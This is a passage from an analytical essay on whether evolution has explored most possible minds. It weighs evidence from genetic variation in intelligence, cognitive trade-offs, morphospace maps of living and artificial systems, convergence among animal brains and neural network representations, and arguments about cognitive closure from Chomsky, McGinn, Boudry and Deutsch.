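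The climate half of the argument has better support. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001), in *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?*, use ice and ocean cores to show that the last glacial period was dry, low in carbon dioxide and prone to large, rapid swings in climate, all of which are very bad for crops. They know of no population that lived mainly on intensive use of plants before the period ended, but several turned to it independently afterwards, some of them quite soon. It is unlikely that separate populations all crossed the same threshold of intelligence just after the climate improved.

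Farming was also not obviously a good idea, so its absence in earlier periods doesn't show that people then were less intelligent. Consumption per person fell when people took up farming, so *The Ant and the Grasshopper*, a paper that links the invention of agriculture to the seasons, has to explain why they did.

If climate determined when civilisation began, people may have been intelligent enough for it long before then. Richerson and Boyd, in *Institutional Evolution in the Holocene*, argue that the capacity for cumulative culture, in which each generation builds on what earlier ones learned, evolved over several hundred thousand years, before complex societies appeared. During that time, human intelligence could have risen somewhat above the minimum needed for civilisation.

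They may also have changed since. Akbari and colleagues found that over the last 10,000 years, some combinations of genetic variants in West Eurasia shifted by about one standard deviation of the variation among people today. (A standard deviation is a measure of spread, equal to 15 points on an IQ test.) Some of the combinations that became more common now predict higher scores on measures of cognitive performance. But those predictions come from industrial societies, and Akbari and colleagues say it is unclear what the same variants did for people in the past. They found the strongest signs of selection in variants for blood and immunity, and no general excess of selection for behavioural or psychiatric traits. In *How human evolution has been speeding up*, the anthropologist Hawks, who had argued for such an acceleration almost twenty years earlier, takes the results as confirmation. Even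 so, a shift of one standard deviation in a genetic score would do little to weaken Bostrom's suggestion.

Philosophy Now's *We’re as Smart as the Universe Gets*, by contrast, treats it as a paradox that people are far more intelligent than natural selection would lead us to expect. This doesn't contradict Bostrom, because the two compare us with different standards. Humans could be much cleverer than a forager needs to be and still only just clever enough to build a city.

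A more basic problem is that the recency argument does not show that much better minds are possible. Bostrom's argument places humans near the minimum capability needed to start a civilisation, but it gives no estimate of the maximum a species could reach, which might be only slightly higher.

### From one person to the next

Two strangers' genomes differ at roughly one position in a thousand, and their brains share an architecture, yet people differ greatly in what they can do. The usual example is the mathematician John von Neumann. Enrico Fermi, a Nobel laureate in physics, told a former student that von Neumann was faster at thinking than Fermi by as much as Fermi was faster than the student.

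*On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (Hsu, 2014) cites a 1950s study in which 64 eminent scientists took a difficult test. Their median scores were at a level that fewer than one person in 10,000 reaches. In a later study of gifted 13-year-olds, those who scored at about that level went on to earn more doctorates, patents and tenured posts than those who only just made the top one per cent.

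Not all of the variation in intelligence comes from genes. Raw scores on intelligence tests rose by as much as 30 points over the last century, and Hsu thinks better schooling and living conditions explain much of the rise. But he argues that among people who grew up in good conditions, more than half of the variation is probably genetic.

Hsu then estimates how much a favourable combination of existing variants could raise cognitive ability. Suppose that 10,000 places in the genome affect ability. Each has a "plus" version and a "minus" version, every minus version lowers ability by the same small amount, and the effects add up. Most people have close to the average number of plus versions, because plus versions at some places offset minus versions at others. The typical deviation grows only with the square root of the number of places, so one standard deviation of ability corresponds to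 about √10,000 = 100 plus versions. Hsu guesses that von Neumann was six standard deviations above the mean, or about 600 plus versions more than the average person. Someone with essentially all 10,000 would be roughly 10,000 / 100 = 100 standard deviations above the mean.

That version of the calculation ignores how common the minus versions are. Elsewhere in the paper, Hsu gives an example where each has a frequency of 10 per cent. The average person then carries 1,000 of them, with a standard deviation of about 30. Removing all 1,000 would raise ability by 1,000 / 30, or about 33 standard deviations. This is a third of the headline figure but still more than five times von Neumann's lead over the average person. Nobody like this has ever lived, and we shouldn't expect anybody to have, because the chance of inheriting no minus versions is 0.9^10,000, or less than one in 10^457, and only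 about 10^11 people have ever existed.

The figure of 10,000 places is uncertain. Hsu compared pairs of people to see whether those who differed more in ability also differed at more places in their genomes. They seemed to differ at about 40 extra places per standard deviation, which gives roughly 10,000 in total. But the sample contained only a few thousand people, and the random noise was larger than the signal, at between 50 and 100 places. Hsu concludes mainly that the true number isn't much above 10,000. If it were 1,000, the best possible genome in the same example would be only about ten standard deviations above average.

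#### Whether the effects add up

Within the normal range, the effects seem to be mostly additive. The IQ scores of identical twins raised apart have a correlation of 0.77. For ordinary siblings raised apart, who share about half as much of their variable DNA, the correlation is 0.38. Hsu's explanation is that when minus versions are rare, any particular pair seldom occurs in the same person, so interactions between the two contribute little to the differences between people.

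The best genome would be far outside the normal range. Geneticists estimate each variant's effect from people who, in Hsu's example, carry about 1,000 other minus versions, so no one has observed what happens when the others are gone. Suppose that 50 of the variants each slightly reduce the supply of energy to neurons. Correcting the first ten might help a lot, but correcting the other 40 might then do nothing because something else would be limiting the brain.

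Readers of *SRG 4*, an instalment of the reading guide to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, argued about this in the comments. One complained that biologists look for the independent contribution of each gene, even though a gene's effect depends on which other variants a person has. Another replied that additive effects account for most of the inherited variation. They could both be right, because additive effects can explain most of the variation among existing people while interactions between genes matter most in combinations of variants that no one has.

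Hsu's best evidence that additivity can hold up comes from farming. Breeders have selected maize for its oil content for more than 100 generations, and the high-oil and low-oil strains now differ by about 32 of the original standard deviations. Wild hens lay about one egg a month, while modern farm hens lay almost one a day. So selection can take a trait well beyond anything in the original population, but physiology can still limit it. A hen's body needs about a day to form an egg, so it can't lay much faster than that, however many helpful variants breeders find. It's also not obvious that intelligence is like oil or eggs, where a breeder only needs more of the same thing.

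Another problem is that IQ scores come from ranking people. Six standard deviations above the mean already corresponds to about one person in a billion, so there aren't enough people for a score of plus 33 standard deviations to mean anything. Hsu's sum is about the number of variants, and ability might rise by much less than the sum suggests, or conceivably by more.

#### Whether the variants do other things

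The same variants could also have drawbacks. *How minimal is our intelligence?* mentions "Algernon's law", which in this context means that any variant that raised intelligence without a downside should have displaced its rivals by now. If many versions persist, the ones that make people smarter probably have a downside.

One possible reply is Hsu's account, that the minus versions are slightly harmful mutations that selection hasn't finished removing. If so, the plus version at each place in the genome is already the common one, and replacing the minus versions might do no harm. His data suggested that most of the relevant variants are rare, as this account predicts, but the same noise affects that result. So it seems fairly likely that some possible human genome would produce a person more capable than anyone alive, though a lead of tens of standard deviations is closer to a guess.

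### When more is worse

In 2011, the psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig argued that there is a general reason to expect greater intelligence to have drawbacks. The Association for Psychological Science's *Why Aren't We Smarter Already?* illustrates their argument with height. It might be nice to be eight feet tall, but most hearts couldn't pump blood that high. Hills and Hertwig think intelligence involves similar tradeoffs. Extra copies of one kind of receptor in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, seem to improve memory, yet they know of no natural population that has them. If better memory were always good and this easy to get, it would be strange that no animal has evolved it.

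Part of their answer is that many mental abilities work best at an intermediate level. Their main example is attention. Anyone working on a problem has to decide when to give up on one approach and try another. Suppose that the total benefit from t seconds on one approach is F(t) = 1 − e^(−0.6t), so that most of the benefit comes early, and that switching to a new approach wastes T = 5 seconds. The benefit per second, counting the switch, is F(t) / (t + T). This is highest when F′(t) = F(t) / (t + T), that is, when the next second on the current approach would bring no more benefit than the average second does. With these numbers, the best time to switch is after about 2.9 seconds. Someone who switches after one second gets 28 per cent less benefit per second, and someone who stays for ten gets 36 per cent less. A drug that made people concentrate for longer would help those who give up too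 soon and harm everyone else.

Some drug trials fit this. Hills and Hertwig report that modafinil, which keeps people awake and alert, improved performance only among people with lower IQs. In a test where people had to find a word that links several others, amphetamines helped those who did badly without the drug and hurt those who did well without it.

Hills and Hertwig also argue that a gain in one ability can cause a loss in another. The Russian psychologist Alexander Luria studied a man named Shereshevskii, whose memory seemed to have no limit. Shereshevskii had trouble recognising faces because he noticed every change of expression, so a face never looked the same twice. Hills and Hertwig suggest that remembering everything makes it harder to pick out what matters. They also mention that people with a large working memory, which holds what we are currently thinking about, more often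 fail to notice their own name in a nearby conversation. If evolution has already found the best balance between two abilities, shifting it towards either one does more harm than good. Hills and Hertwig think evolutionary theory makes a mind that is better at everything extremely unlikely, though not impossible.

This last step goes too far. The calculations about attention give the best setting for a given mind, but they don't limit how good a mind can be. A mind that both worked and switched twice as fast would also have a best time to switch, at about 1.5 seconds, but it would get exactly twice the benefit per second.

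The evidence about people is also mixed. Hsu stresses that people who are above average at one kind of mental task tend to be above average at others, which we wouldn't expect if mental abilities generally came at one another's expense. But this doesn't refute Hills and Hertwig, because brains may differ in overall condition while each still faces trade-offs. Similarly, rich people tend to have both bigger houses and bigger cars, even though every household has to divide its money between the two. A designer who can give a mind more resources doesn't have to accept the brain's balance between abilities, so Hills and Hertwig's argument is much stronger against the idea that a pill could improve the brain than against the idea that a new kind of mind could surpass it.

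### When to expect an improvement on evolution

Bostrom and Sandberg begin from nearly the same question as Hills and Hertwig, but they use it to separate promising enhancements from doubtful ones. Before trying to improve some part of a person, they say, we should ask why we haven't already evolved that way. They accept three kinds of answer:

- **Conditions have changed.** The trait would have cost too much for hunter-gatherers on the savannah, but the cost is now lower or the benefit higher.
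- **Our goals differ from reproduction.** The trait reduces the number of surviving offspring, but we want it anyway. Contraception is the clearest case.
- **Evolution couldn't get there.** The trait needs materials that cells can't make, or a large change with no useful halfway stage, or more time than there has been.

If none of these applies, the enhancement probably has a hidden cost.

One of their examples is a treatment that makes a baby's brain grow somewhat more before birth. Evolution could have produced larger brains, since it had already been enlarging them for a long time, so the last kind of answer does not apply. The proposal passes because conditions have changed. Selection held brain size down because a larger brain would have taken more food from a hungry mother and a larger head would have made birth more dangerous. These reasons are weaker now that many mothers have plenty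 to eat and can have a caesarean.

Passing Bostrom and Sandberg's test removes only one reason for doubt, as they say themselves. The treatment might still fail for an unrelated reason, and enlarging the brain might add little ability even if it worked. If the 0.4 correlation between brain size and ability were entirely due to larger brains causing higher ability, an increase of one standard deviation in size would add 0.4 standard deviations of ability, or six IQ points. Reaching von Neumann's level would take a brain 15 standard deviations larger than average, and carrying a baby with a brain that large would be unsafe for the mother even with a caesarean.

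A drug that reduces the need for sleep doesn't pass as easily. Now that food is plentiful, people could do without most sleep if its only function were to save energy. But sleep has other functions that scientists understand poorly, and the drug might interfere with them.

Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, apply the test to a case where the trade-off is between mental abilities. Selection has had little time to act on mathematics or reading as such, so fairly small changes to the brain might make people much better at both. Those changes might leave less cortex for smell, navigation or detecting movement. Hills and Hertwig would expect such a trade-off, and Bostrom and colleagues can agree. But someone who works with spreadsheets all day might gladly accept it.

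### Variety or ability

Only the premise about small steps gives much support to the claim about variety. If selection can't reach designs that need many simultaneous changes or materials no cell can make, then brains fill only the part of the space of possible minds near their ancestors. The limits on food and birth strengthen this a little, because they exclude designs that are very large or use a lot of power. But most of the unreachable minds could still be worse than ours.

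The other three premises are about ability. The limits on food, birth and signal speed are the best evidence, because we can say what an animal would have had to give up for more ability and why a machine wouldn't have to. The recency argument is weaker, since it depends on what delayed civilisation and gives no upper limit. The differences between people suggest that evolution left some ability unused, but they aren't evidence about the variety of possible minds. Someone with all of Hsu's plus versions would still have a human brain, and would still be inside the human dot on Yudkowsky's map.

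## Empty regions among known minds: accident or constraint?

If evolution never produced most possible minds, a map of the known ones should have gaps where the others would be. Biologists already draw such maps for bodies. They plot each species as a point in a morphospace, whose axes are a few chosen traits, and try to explain why some regions are crowded and others empty.

The American palaeontologist David Raup introduced the method in the 1960s with coiled shells. As *Morphospace, Responsibility and The Ethics of Form* recounts, he described a shell with four numbers: the shape of its growing edge, how fast that edge expands, how much each turn overlaps the one before, and where the edge sits relative to the axis. A computer could then draw the shell for any combination, which let Raup identify exactly which possible shells no animal has grown.

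Most morphospaces aren't like this. *Extinction and morphospace occupation* explains that researchers usually build them from measured specimens, without specifying the limits of what is possible. Some of these spaces have few gaps. *A rich diversity of opercle bone shape among teleost fishes* found that one of the bones covering a fish's gills varies enough in shape to largely fill its morphospace. Minds are harder to map than shells or bones, because nobody has a formula that generates minds from a few numbers, and it isn't obvious what to measure.

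### Three maps of cognition

*Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, January 2026) presents three maps anyway. It defines "cognition" as any capacity to sense, process and respond to information, so it includes single cells that may have no model of their surroundings.

| Map | Axes | Some of the systems on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Living systems without neurons | Spatial, computational and developmental complexity | Bacteria, slime moulds, organoids (lab-grown tissues that resemble organs), xenobots (moving bodies that researchers build from animal cells) |
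| Neural and artificial systems | Agency, computational complexity, interaction between agents | Ant colonies, honeybees, humans, swarms of robots |
| Pairs of a human and an AI system | Complexity of the AI, human control, depth of exchange | ELIZA (an early chatbot), Aibo (a robot pet), large language models |

The axes of the last map aren't quite settled, because the caption of its diagram replaces human control with the complexity of the human's thinking.

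Like *The Morphospace of Consciousness* (2017), Solé and colleagues placed the systems relative to one another without measuring them. Their maps can show that a honeybee has more agency than a robot, but not how much more. Stretching an axis until a gap looked twice as wide wouldn't contradict any of the evidence. The maps therefore can't show what share of possible minds is missing, for the same reason that Yudkowsky's couldn't. They can only suggest which combinations of traits are missing.

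### Why artificial systems have low agency

The most striking gap is on the map of neural and artificial systems, where a large empty region separates humans from artificial systems. The artificial systems cluster where computational complexity is high and agency is low.

By agency, Solé and colleagues mean a system's capacity to regulate its dealings with its environment so that it continues to exist as an organised whole. They also give a formula. Let x(t) be the state of the system at time t, let E(t) be the state of its environment, and let V(x, E) measure how far the system is from breaking down, for instance by starving. The system's policy π gives the probability of each action in each situation. Its expected total viability up to time T is

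J(π) = 𝔼[ ∫₀ᵀ V(x(t), E(t)) dt ],

where 𝔼 means the average over everything that might happen if the system follows π. Agency is then 𝒜 = |∂J/∂π|, or how much J changes when the policy changes slightly.

If a hungry mouse looks for food with probability p, and its total viability over a day is J = 2 + 8p, then its agency is 8. A chess program might have J = 10 whatever moves it plays, because someone else keeps the computer running, so its agency is zero.

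The formula doesn't always match the verbal definition. Suppose the mouse also spends a fraction q of its time watching for owls, and J = 10 − 20(q − 0.3)². Watching too little or too much is dangerous, so the choice matters to the mouse's survival. But at the best value, q = 0.3, the slope is zero, so by the formula a perfectly adapted mouse would have no agency in this respect. Comparing the system's policy with a random one would probably be better.

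On either version, the gap has little to do with intelligence. Solé and colleagues explain it by noting that people can copy, pause, reset and restart an artificial system without any loss to it, and that its goals come from outside. A program that proved theorems better than any mathematician would still have low agency if its survival didn't depend on the proofs. An engineer could also move a program across the gap without making it smarter. If the program had to pay for its own server, and its owner deleted it when the money ran out, its survival would depend heavily on its choices. This part of the map may be empty mainly because few people want software like that.

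### What a gap can mean

An empty region might contain designs that nobody has tried, designs that evolution can't reach in small steps, designs that break down, or designs that work but are useless. Engineers sometimes run into the third problem when they add genes to a living cell and kill it. The choice of axes can also leave a region empty. A map of animals by number of neurons and weight of brain would have a large empty corner for heavy brains with hardly any neurons, but no one would expect to find new designs there. Raup assumed that his four numbers could vary independently, while Solé and colleagues acknowledge that some of their axes can't.

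They explain the gaps differently from map to map. They say the gaps among systems without neurons are possible forms of cognition that neither evolution nor engineers have produced yet. In the map of neural and artificial systems, they attribute the gaps to the way people design machines. The region of human–AI pairs with complex AI and rich conversation was mostly empty until large language models filled it. Yet their closing discussion attributes the gaps in all three maps to "deep constraints and trade-offs". This may be true of some gaps, but it can't be true of one that filled as soon as engineers had the right software.

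One of the co-authors, the biologist Michael Levin, had already argued for the optimistic reading in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME)* (2022), which calls the life forms on Earth "just a tiny sample of the true variety of possible beings". The best evidence for this is how well living tissue copes with arrangements that evolution never prepared it for. Tadpoles with eyes on their tails instead of their heads can still learn visual tasks, and a plate of neurons can learn to fly a simulated aircraft. So some empty regions near existing animals are probably within reach. These experiments are weaker evidence about designs that don't use living cells.

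The biologist Salazar-Ciudad raises a more basic objection in *Why call it developmental bias when it is just development?* (2021). There are infinitely many forms that we don't observe, so asking why a particular one is missing makes sense only if we had some reason to expect it.

Researchers can sometimes work out what pattern to expect before selection acts. *Morphological Evolution* describes 594,000 robot bodies that evolved over 100 generations but occupied only 190 combinations of segments and branches. The first generation, created at random, already had more branching bodies than long thin ones, so the process that turned genes into bodies seems to have produced some of the pattern before selection began. To do the same for minds, researchers would need a random sample of unselected designs.

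### Minsky's counting machines

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had tried something similar with programs. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), he argued that intelligent aliens would think enough like us for us to talk to them. As part of his case, he tried to list all possible computer programs, starting with the simplest, and wrote each one as a short list of rules for a Turing machine.

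Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow examined the first few thousand machines. Some stopped, many erased their input, and most got stuck in a loop. The few that did anything interesting all repeatedly made a string of symbols longer by one, which is in effect counting. Minsky expected that any machine that counted differently would be so much more complicated that a mind would find the ordinary way first.

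He concluded that when two fairly simple processes produce similar things, those things tend to be identical, which he called the sparseness principle. For example, there is no number system just like ours except that it lacks the number 4. If two plus two is 5, then 5 has to be even, so 7 and 9 have to be even too, and once we have fixed everything, we have only renamed the old numbers. We could instead treat 139 and 145 as the same number, but then 6 equals zero and 4 plus 5 equals 3, so the system doesn't work for counting sheep.

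The region around arithmetic is the clearest example of a gap caused by a real constraint. It is empty because no possible mind could occupy it.

Minsky's other argument is about scarcity. Every problem-solver has limited time, space and materials, so it needs ways to keep track of them. He thought this would lead any intelligent species to the ideas of objects, causes and goals. If a scene has 50 features, there are 2^50, or about a quadrillion, sets of features that a mind might attend to. A mind that took in each scene as an indivisible whole would never see the same thing twice, so it could never learn from experience. To learn, a mind has to divide the world into parts that turn up again.

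Minsky called his arguments "very weak", and the step from counting to objects and causes is the weakest part. A few thousand tiny machines produced something like arithmetic, but nothing like the idea of an object. Which programs count as simple also depends on the programming language, especially for very short programs. A Turing machine moves along a tape and writes symbols, so it isn't surprising that lengthening a row of symbols is one of the first things it can do. Minsky also expected the principle to fail for complicated ideas, which can have many variations. Human thought contains many complicated ideas, so his argument may support a shared starting point more than a shared way of thinking.

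### Crows, octopuses and apes

Evolution is a rough version of the experiment with real minds. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould suggested that replaying the history of life would produce different animals with different minds. But Solé and Seoane (2022), in *Evolution of Brains and Computers*, point to the camera eye, which has a lens and a light-sensitive surface and evolved separately in several groups, including jellyfish, octopuses and vertebrates. If intelligence evolves in the same way, the gaps between known minds might be permanent.

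Crows and apes are the usual test case. Their lineages split about 320 million years ago, according to *Time in mind*, a review of research on memory and time. Both groups seem to plan flexibly for the future and to remember what happened where and when. In *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, ravens did about as well as adult great apes on similar tests. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* describes a study in which ravens, jackdaws and New Caledonian crows matched great apes at controlling their movements, despite having much smaller brains. Mammals rely on the prefrontal cortex, which has six layers, for this kind of control. Birds lack this structure, but a differently organised region, the caudolateral nidopallium, may do the same job.

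Octopuses and their relatives are much more distant from us, since their ancestors separated from ours more than 550 million years ago. An octopus has about 500 million neurons, roughly as many as a dog, but three-fifths of them are in its arms. *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?* reports that only about 30,000 nerve fibres connect the brain, the optic lobes and the nervous system of the arms, whereas about a million fibres run from a single human eye. The brain selects an action, and the neurons in the arms determine most of the details. Most regions of the octopus brain also seem to lack a map of the body, although a recent study described in *Cephalopod Behavior* found such a map in part of the squid brain.

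Even so, octopuses can learn to find their way through a maze and to unscrew a jar for food, though *On the importance of integrating comparative anatomy and One Health perspectives* adds that they learn slowly. *Time in mind* describes an experiment in which researchers taught cuttlefish that the same cue led to different outcomes in different settings. After a delay, the researchers showed them cues that looked identical, so the cuttlefish could choose correctly only by remembering where and under what conditions they had learned each rule. They could do this even though they lack a hippocampus, which helps mammals remember.

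So quite different brains can support some of the same abilities. But three things make this weaker evidence for convergence than it looks.

Some of the abilities may be inherited from a common ancestor. The psychologist Euan Macphail proposed that all vertebrates solve problems with the same general mechanisms, to the same level of ability. If he was right, crows and apes are alike because neither has changed much since their common ancestor. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* gives evidence against this. Pinyon jays, which live in flocks of up to 500, do better than the less social western scrub-jay at transitive inference (working out from "A beats B" and "B beats C" that A beats C). This suggests that a complicated social life favours better reasoning, and so that some of the similarity between crows and apes evolved separately. It is less clear that octopuses followed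 the same route, since they aren't social.

Another problem is that researchers choose what to test. Miller, Claisse and colleagues (2026) note in *Development of cognition in corvids* that early work on animal minds concentrated on primates because it aimed to find the roots of human intelligence. Barton and Barrett (2025) argue in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* that the field still takes its list of abilities from human psychology. Some researchers call crows "feathered apes", which treats primates as the standard of comparison. Tests might never reveal an ability that octopuses have and humans lack, because nobody would think to look for it.

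Finally, similar behaviour doesn't prove similar thinking. The raven researchers acknowledge this, and add that their tests may have been too coarse to detect differences between the species. Barton and Barrett go further and doubt that we can separate thinking from sensing and moving at all. In monkeys and humans, for example, much of the cortex that seems to be used for thinking also processes vision. If they are right, we should expect an animal with eight nearly independent arms to have a rather different mind, even if it can open a jar. This seems a good reason to doubt that octopus minds are much like ours, but the cuttlefish result still shows at least that two very different animals can use the same information about the past.

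### Networks that group things alike

AI systems offer another test, since researchers can look inside them. A neural network turns each picture or sentence into a list of numbers, called its representation, and things that the network treats as similar get similar lists. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that as networks improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. In this analogy, pictures and words are different shadows of the same world.

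Huh and colleagues measured how alike two networks are by taking an item, finding its nearest neighbours according to each network, and calculating what fraction of the neighbours are the same. Among 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks were more alike. They then compared vision models with language models, using Wikipedia pictures and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its grouping of the captions resembled the vision models' grouping of the pictures.

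They suggest three causes. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and networks prefer simple solutions. They also show how convergence could happen in an idealised world. Some networks learn representations in which the similarity of two items a and b, apart from a constant, is

log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ],

where P(a, b) is how often the two occur close together and P(a) and P(b) are how often each occurs overall. If lemons and yellow things turn up together eight times as often as they would by chance, their similarity is log 8. If every event in the world had exactly one picture and exactly one description, these frequencies would be the same for pictures and for words, and so would the similarities. Real colours fit this fairly well. Networks that learn only from text, or only from which colours occur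 together in pictures, arrange colours roughly as human vision does.

Huh and colleagues point out that some ideas are easier to express in words than in images. "I believe in the freedom of speech", for example, is hard to convey in a picture. The agreement between vision and language models was also modest, at 0.16 out of a possible 1. On average, the two networks share fewer than two of each item's ten nearest neighbours.

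#### Correcting for chance

Some of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that on many measures, wider networks, which represent each input with a longer list of numbers, look more alike even when their representations are unrelated. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances to match by luck. Larger networks tend to be both wider and deeper, so they would seem to converge even if their representations weren't becoming more alike.

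Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the captions, so that each picture had the wrong one, to measure how similar the networks looked by chance. After the correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a common measure of overall structure, but stayed near 0.85 for nearest neighbours. Unrelated representations would share only about 1 per cent of their ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items, so the 16 per cent that Huh and colleagues found is small but probably not luck. Gröger and colleagues conclude that better networks are similar in which things they place near each other, but not in the distances between them.

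In September, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) disputed part of this. It reports that networks agree to some extent on how larger groups of items are arranged across the whole space, as well as on which items are close neighbours. The broader agreement weakens as the test becomes stricter about exact distances. Neither study found that the networks' spaces have the same scale.

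#### One reality or one upbringing

Critics also question what the remaining similarity means. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) studied language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion weights. They were most alike in the layers that process the input, and more alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. Networks that had learned nothing at all, because their weights were still random, were even more alike than trained ones. This suggests that a good part of the similarity comes from the shared architecture. (The study used one of the measures that Gröger and colleagues showed to be inflated by chance, so the figure for untrained networks may itself be too high.)

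*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the philosophical objection that an internal structure shared by two networks need not represent a single underlying reality, since both could have picked up the same misleading correlations. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that researchers still don't agree on what the networks are supposed to be converging to.

The networks also aren't independent, which matters more for the question of possible minds. People took the photographs, wrote the captions and built the networks, often by improving on one another's designs. Huh and colleagues admit that AI researchers often aim for human-like systems, and that this could produce convergence "even if other kinds of intelligence are in fact possible". They also don't expect convergence in systems that do only one job. So the results show that many systems from one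 technical tradition become more alike as they improve. A network that had learned from a bat's echoes, or from data that no human had chosen, would be a better test.

Even complete convergence wouldn't put a limit on ability, since minds with the same representations could still think at very different speeds.

### Shared knowledge, different designs and goals

Minsky's argument and the research on networks are mainly about what minds represent. Architecture is a separate matter, since a pocket calculator and a child using an abacus can get the same answers to arithmetic problems without having similar parts.

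Architectures show some convergence too. Solé and Seoane point out that neurons and the units of artificial networks both respond when their combined input passes a threshold, and that gene networks inside cells work similarly. In both the visual system and many artificial networks, early stages detect edges and later ones assemble them into objects. But engineers copied much of this from biology, so it isn't independent evidence.

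The wiring of computer chips is a better example. Chips and brains both have to connect many parts without using too much space or material. In both, the number of connections C between a block of N units and the rest of the system roughly follows Rent's rule, C = kN^p, where k is the average number of connections per unit and p is between 0 and 1. If p were 0.75, a block with 16 times as many units would have only 8 times as many outside connections. Solé and Seoane report that the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* and the human cortex both have p close to the most efficient value for a system built of modules within modules. This looks like a real constraint on any mind with physical wiring, but a loose one, because it allows both the human brain and the nervous system of a worm with 302 neurons.

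Convergence in goals has the least support. A fox and a rabbit both need to know where the burrow is and how fast the other can run, but they want opposite things. Minsky thought every intelligent species would use goals to organise its time, but those goals could differ. He allowed that very advanced aliens might have concerns we couldn't understand. The network studies mostly compare how systems group pictures and text, and *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly explored whether convergence extends to models of actions and their effects. Animals share some broad goals, such as staying alive long enough to breed, because those that lacked them left few descendants. A mind that selection had not shaped this way could know everything an animal knows without caring whether it survives.

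## Could there be thoughts that no human can think?

Two minds can differ in wiring, speed and goals and still be capable of all the same thoughts. Some philosophers think there are ideas the human mind can't form, however long it tries. Jerry Fodor (1983) called this "Epistemic Boundedness", meaning that innate features of the mind limit which problems people can solve, and so what they can know. Most writers now call it cognitive closure. If people have this limit, some other kind of mind might have thoughts that it could never explain to us. The physicist David Deutsch thinks this is impossible because he believes people can understand anything that has an explanation.

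### Rats and prime numbers

The linguist Noam Chomsky illustrates closure with a rat in a maze. Rats can learn very complicated mazes. But according to *Cognitive Capacity*, an essay on Chomsky's example, they can't learn one where the way out is to turn right at every prime-numbered branch (the second, third, fifth, seventh, eleventh and so on). More practice presumably wouldn't help, because a rat has no concept of a prime. Humans are mammals too, so it seems natural to expect that we also have limits.

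Chomsky distinguishes "problems", which human minds are equipped to solve, from "mysteries", which they aren't. He returned to the subject in a 2014 lecture, *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*. Critics call this view "mysterianism", but Chomsky thinks "truism" would be a better name, according to SelfAwarePatterns' *The mechanical philosophy and mysterianism* (2020).

The philosopher Colin McGinn gave the standard definition of cognitive closure in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can't extend to a grasp of it. Closure is therefore relative to the kind of mind, so a monkey may be able to form an idea that no rat can, and a human may be able to form one that no monkey can. A property can be real even if a mind is closed to it. For example, monkeys' bodies contain electrons, though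 monkeys presumably can't conceive of electrons.

McGinn also describes what closure might be like for a mind that has it. His example is a mind whose ideas are all copies of things it has perceived, which is how the philosopher David Hume thought human minds work. Such a mind could watch ice melt and wonder why, but it could never form the idea of an atom, so it would be permanently puzzled by things that physics explains easily.

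McGinn thinks people are in this position with consciousness. Some natural property of the brain must explain why we have experiences, but he argues that we can't form the concept of it. Part of his argument is that a full theory of consciousness would explain how a bat's brain produces the experience of echolocation, so anyone who understood the theory would seem to know what that experience is like. He thinks no human can know this, since we don't have such experiences. Even if he is right, we might be able to grasp the part of the theory that covers people. He also grants that the long failure to explain consciousness is only suggestive evidence for his view.

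### Questions that dogs cannot ask

Boudry (2019), in *Human intelligence*, reports the philosopher Daniel Dennett's objection to these comparisons with animals. A dog will never find out whether there is a largest prime, but it can't understand the question either, whereas people can ask about consciousness, discuss the question and improve it. Boudry doubts that there is a class of questions that we understand perfectly well but can never answer.

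McGinn's imaginary mind is a partial reply, because it can notice a puzzle without being able to form the answer. But the more likely cases of closure are questions that no human can even ask. Boudry accepts that we can't rule these out, but argues that we can't say anything about them. This is a good reason not to declare any particular question unanswerable, but it is a weaker reply to the claim that other minds could have thoughts that we can't. That claim is true if any such thoughts exist, and we wouldn't expect to be able to give an example.

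Boudry's best argument comes from history. He imagines alien anthropologists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago and finding people with no writing, mathematics or scientific instruments. The aliens might have reported that these apes would never know about bacteria or curved space, because their brains evolved to deal with medium-sized objects nearby. They would have been wrong, though human biology has hardly changed since. People got past their limits with telescopes, notebooks and equations, and by building on one another's work. So anyone who claims a problem is closed to us has to show that no combination of such tools would help, and Boudry thinks McGinn hasn't done this.

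Boudry also points out that "closed" can mean either that people might never find the true theory of something, or that they might find it and be unable to make sense of it. He and Michael Vlerick developed this distinction in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017). Quantum mechanics may already be an example of the second meaning. Its predictions are extremely accurate, and engineers use it, but the physicist Richard Feynman said that nobody understands it. Tools can take us a very long way if we only need to find the theory, but they may not if we also have to understand it.

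### From universal computers to universal explainers

Chomsky's inference from rats to people assumes that every mind has its own kind of limits. Computers show why this might be false. A pocket calculator can't run a chess program, however long it has, but an old home computer can run any program that a supercomputer can, given enough time and storage. Once a machine passes a fairly low threshold, better hardware makes it faster without adding to what it can compute. If minds have a similar threshold, with people above it and rats below, we can't infer our limits from theirs.

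Deutsch thinks there is such a threshold, and calls anything above it a "universal explainer". He set out his reasoning in *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. It has roughly four steps:

1. A brain can run any program, apart from limits of speed and memory. (Hassabis said much the same in his dispute with LeCun.)
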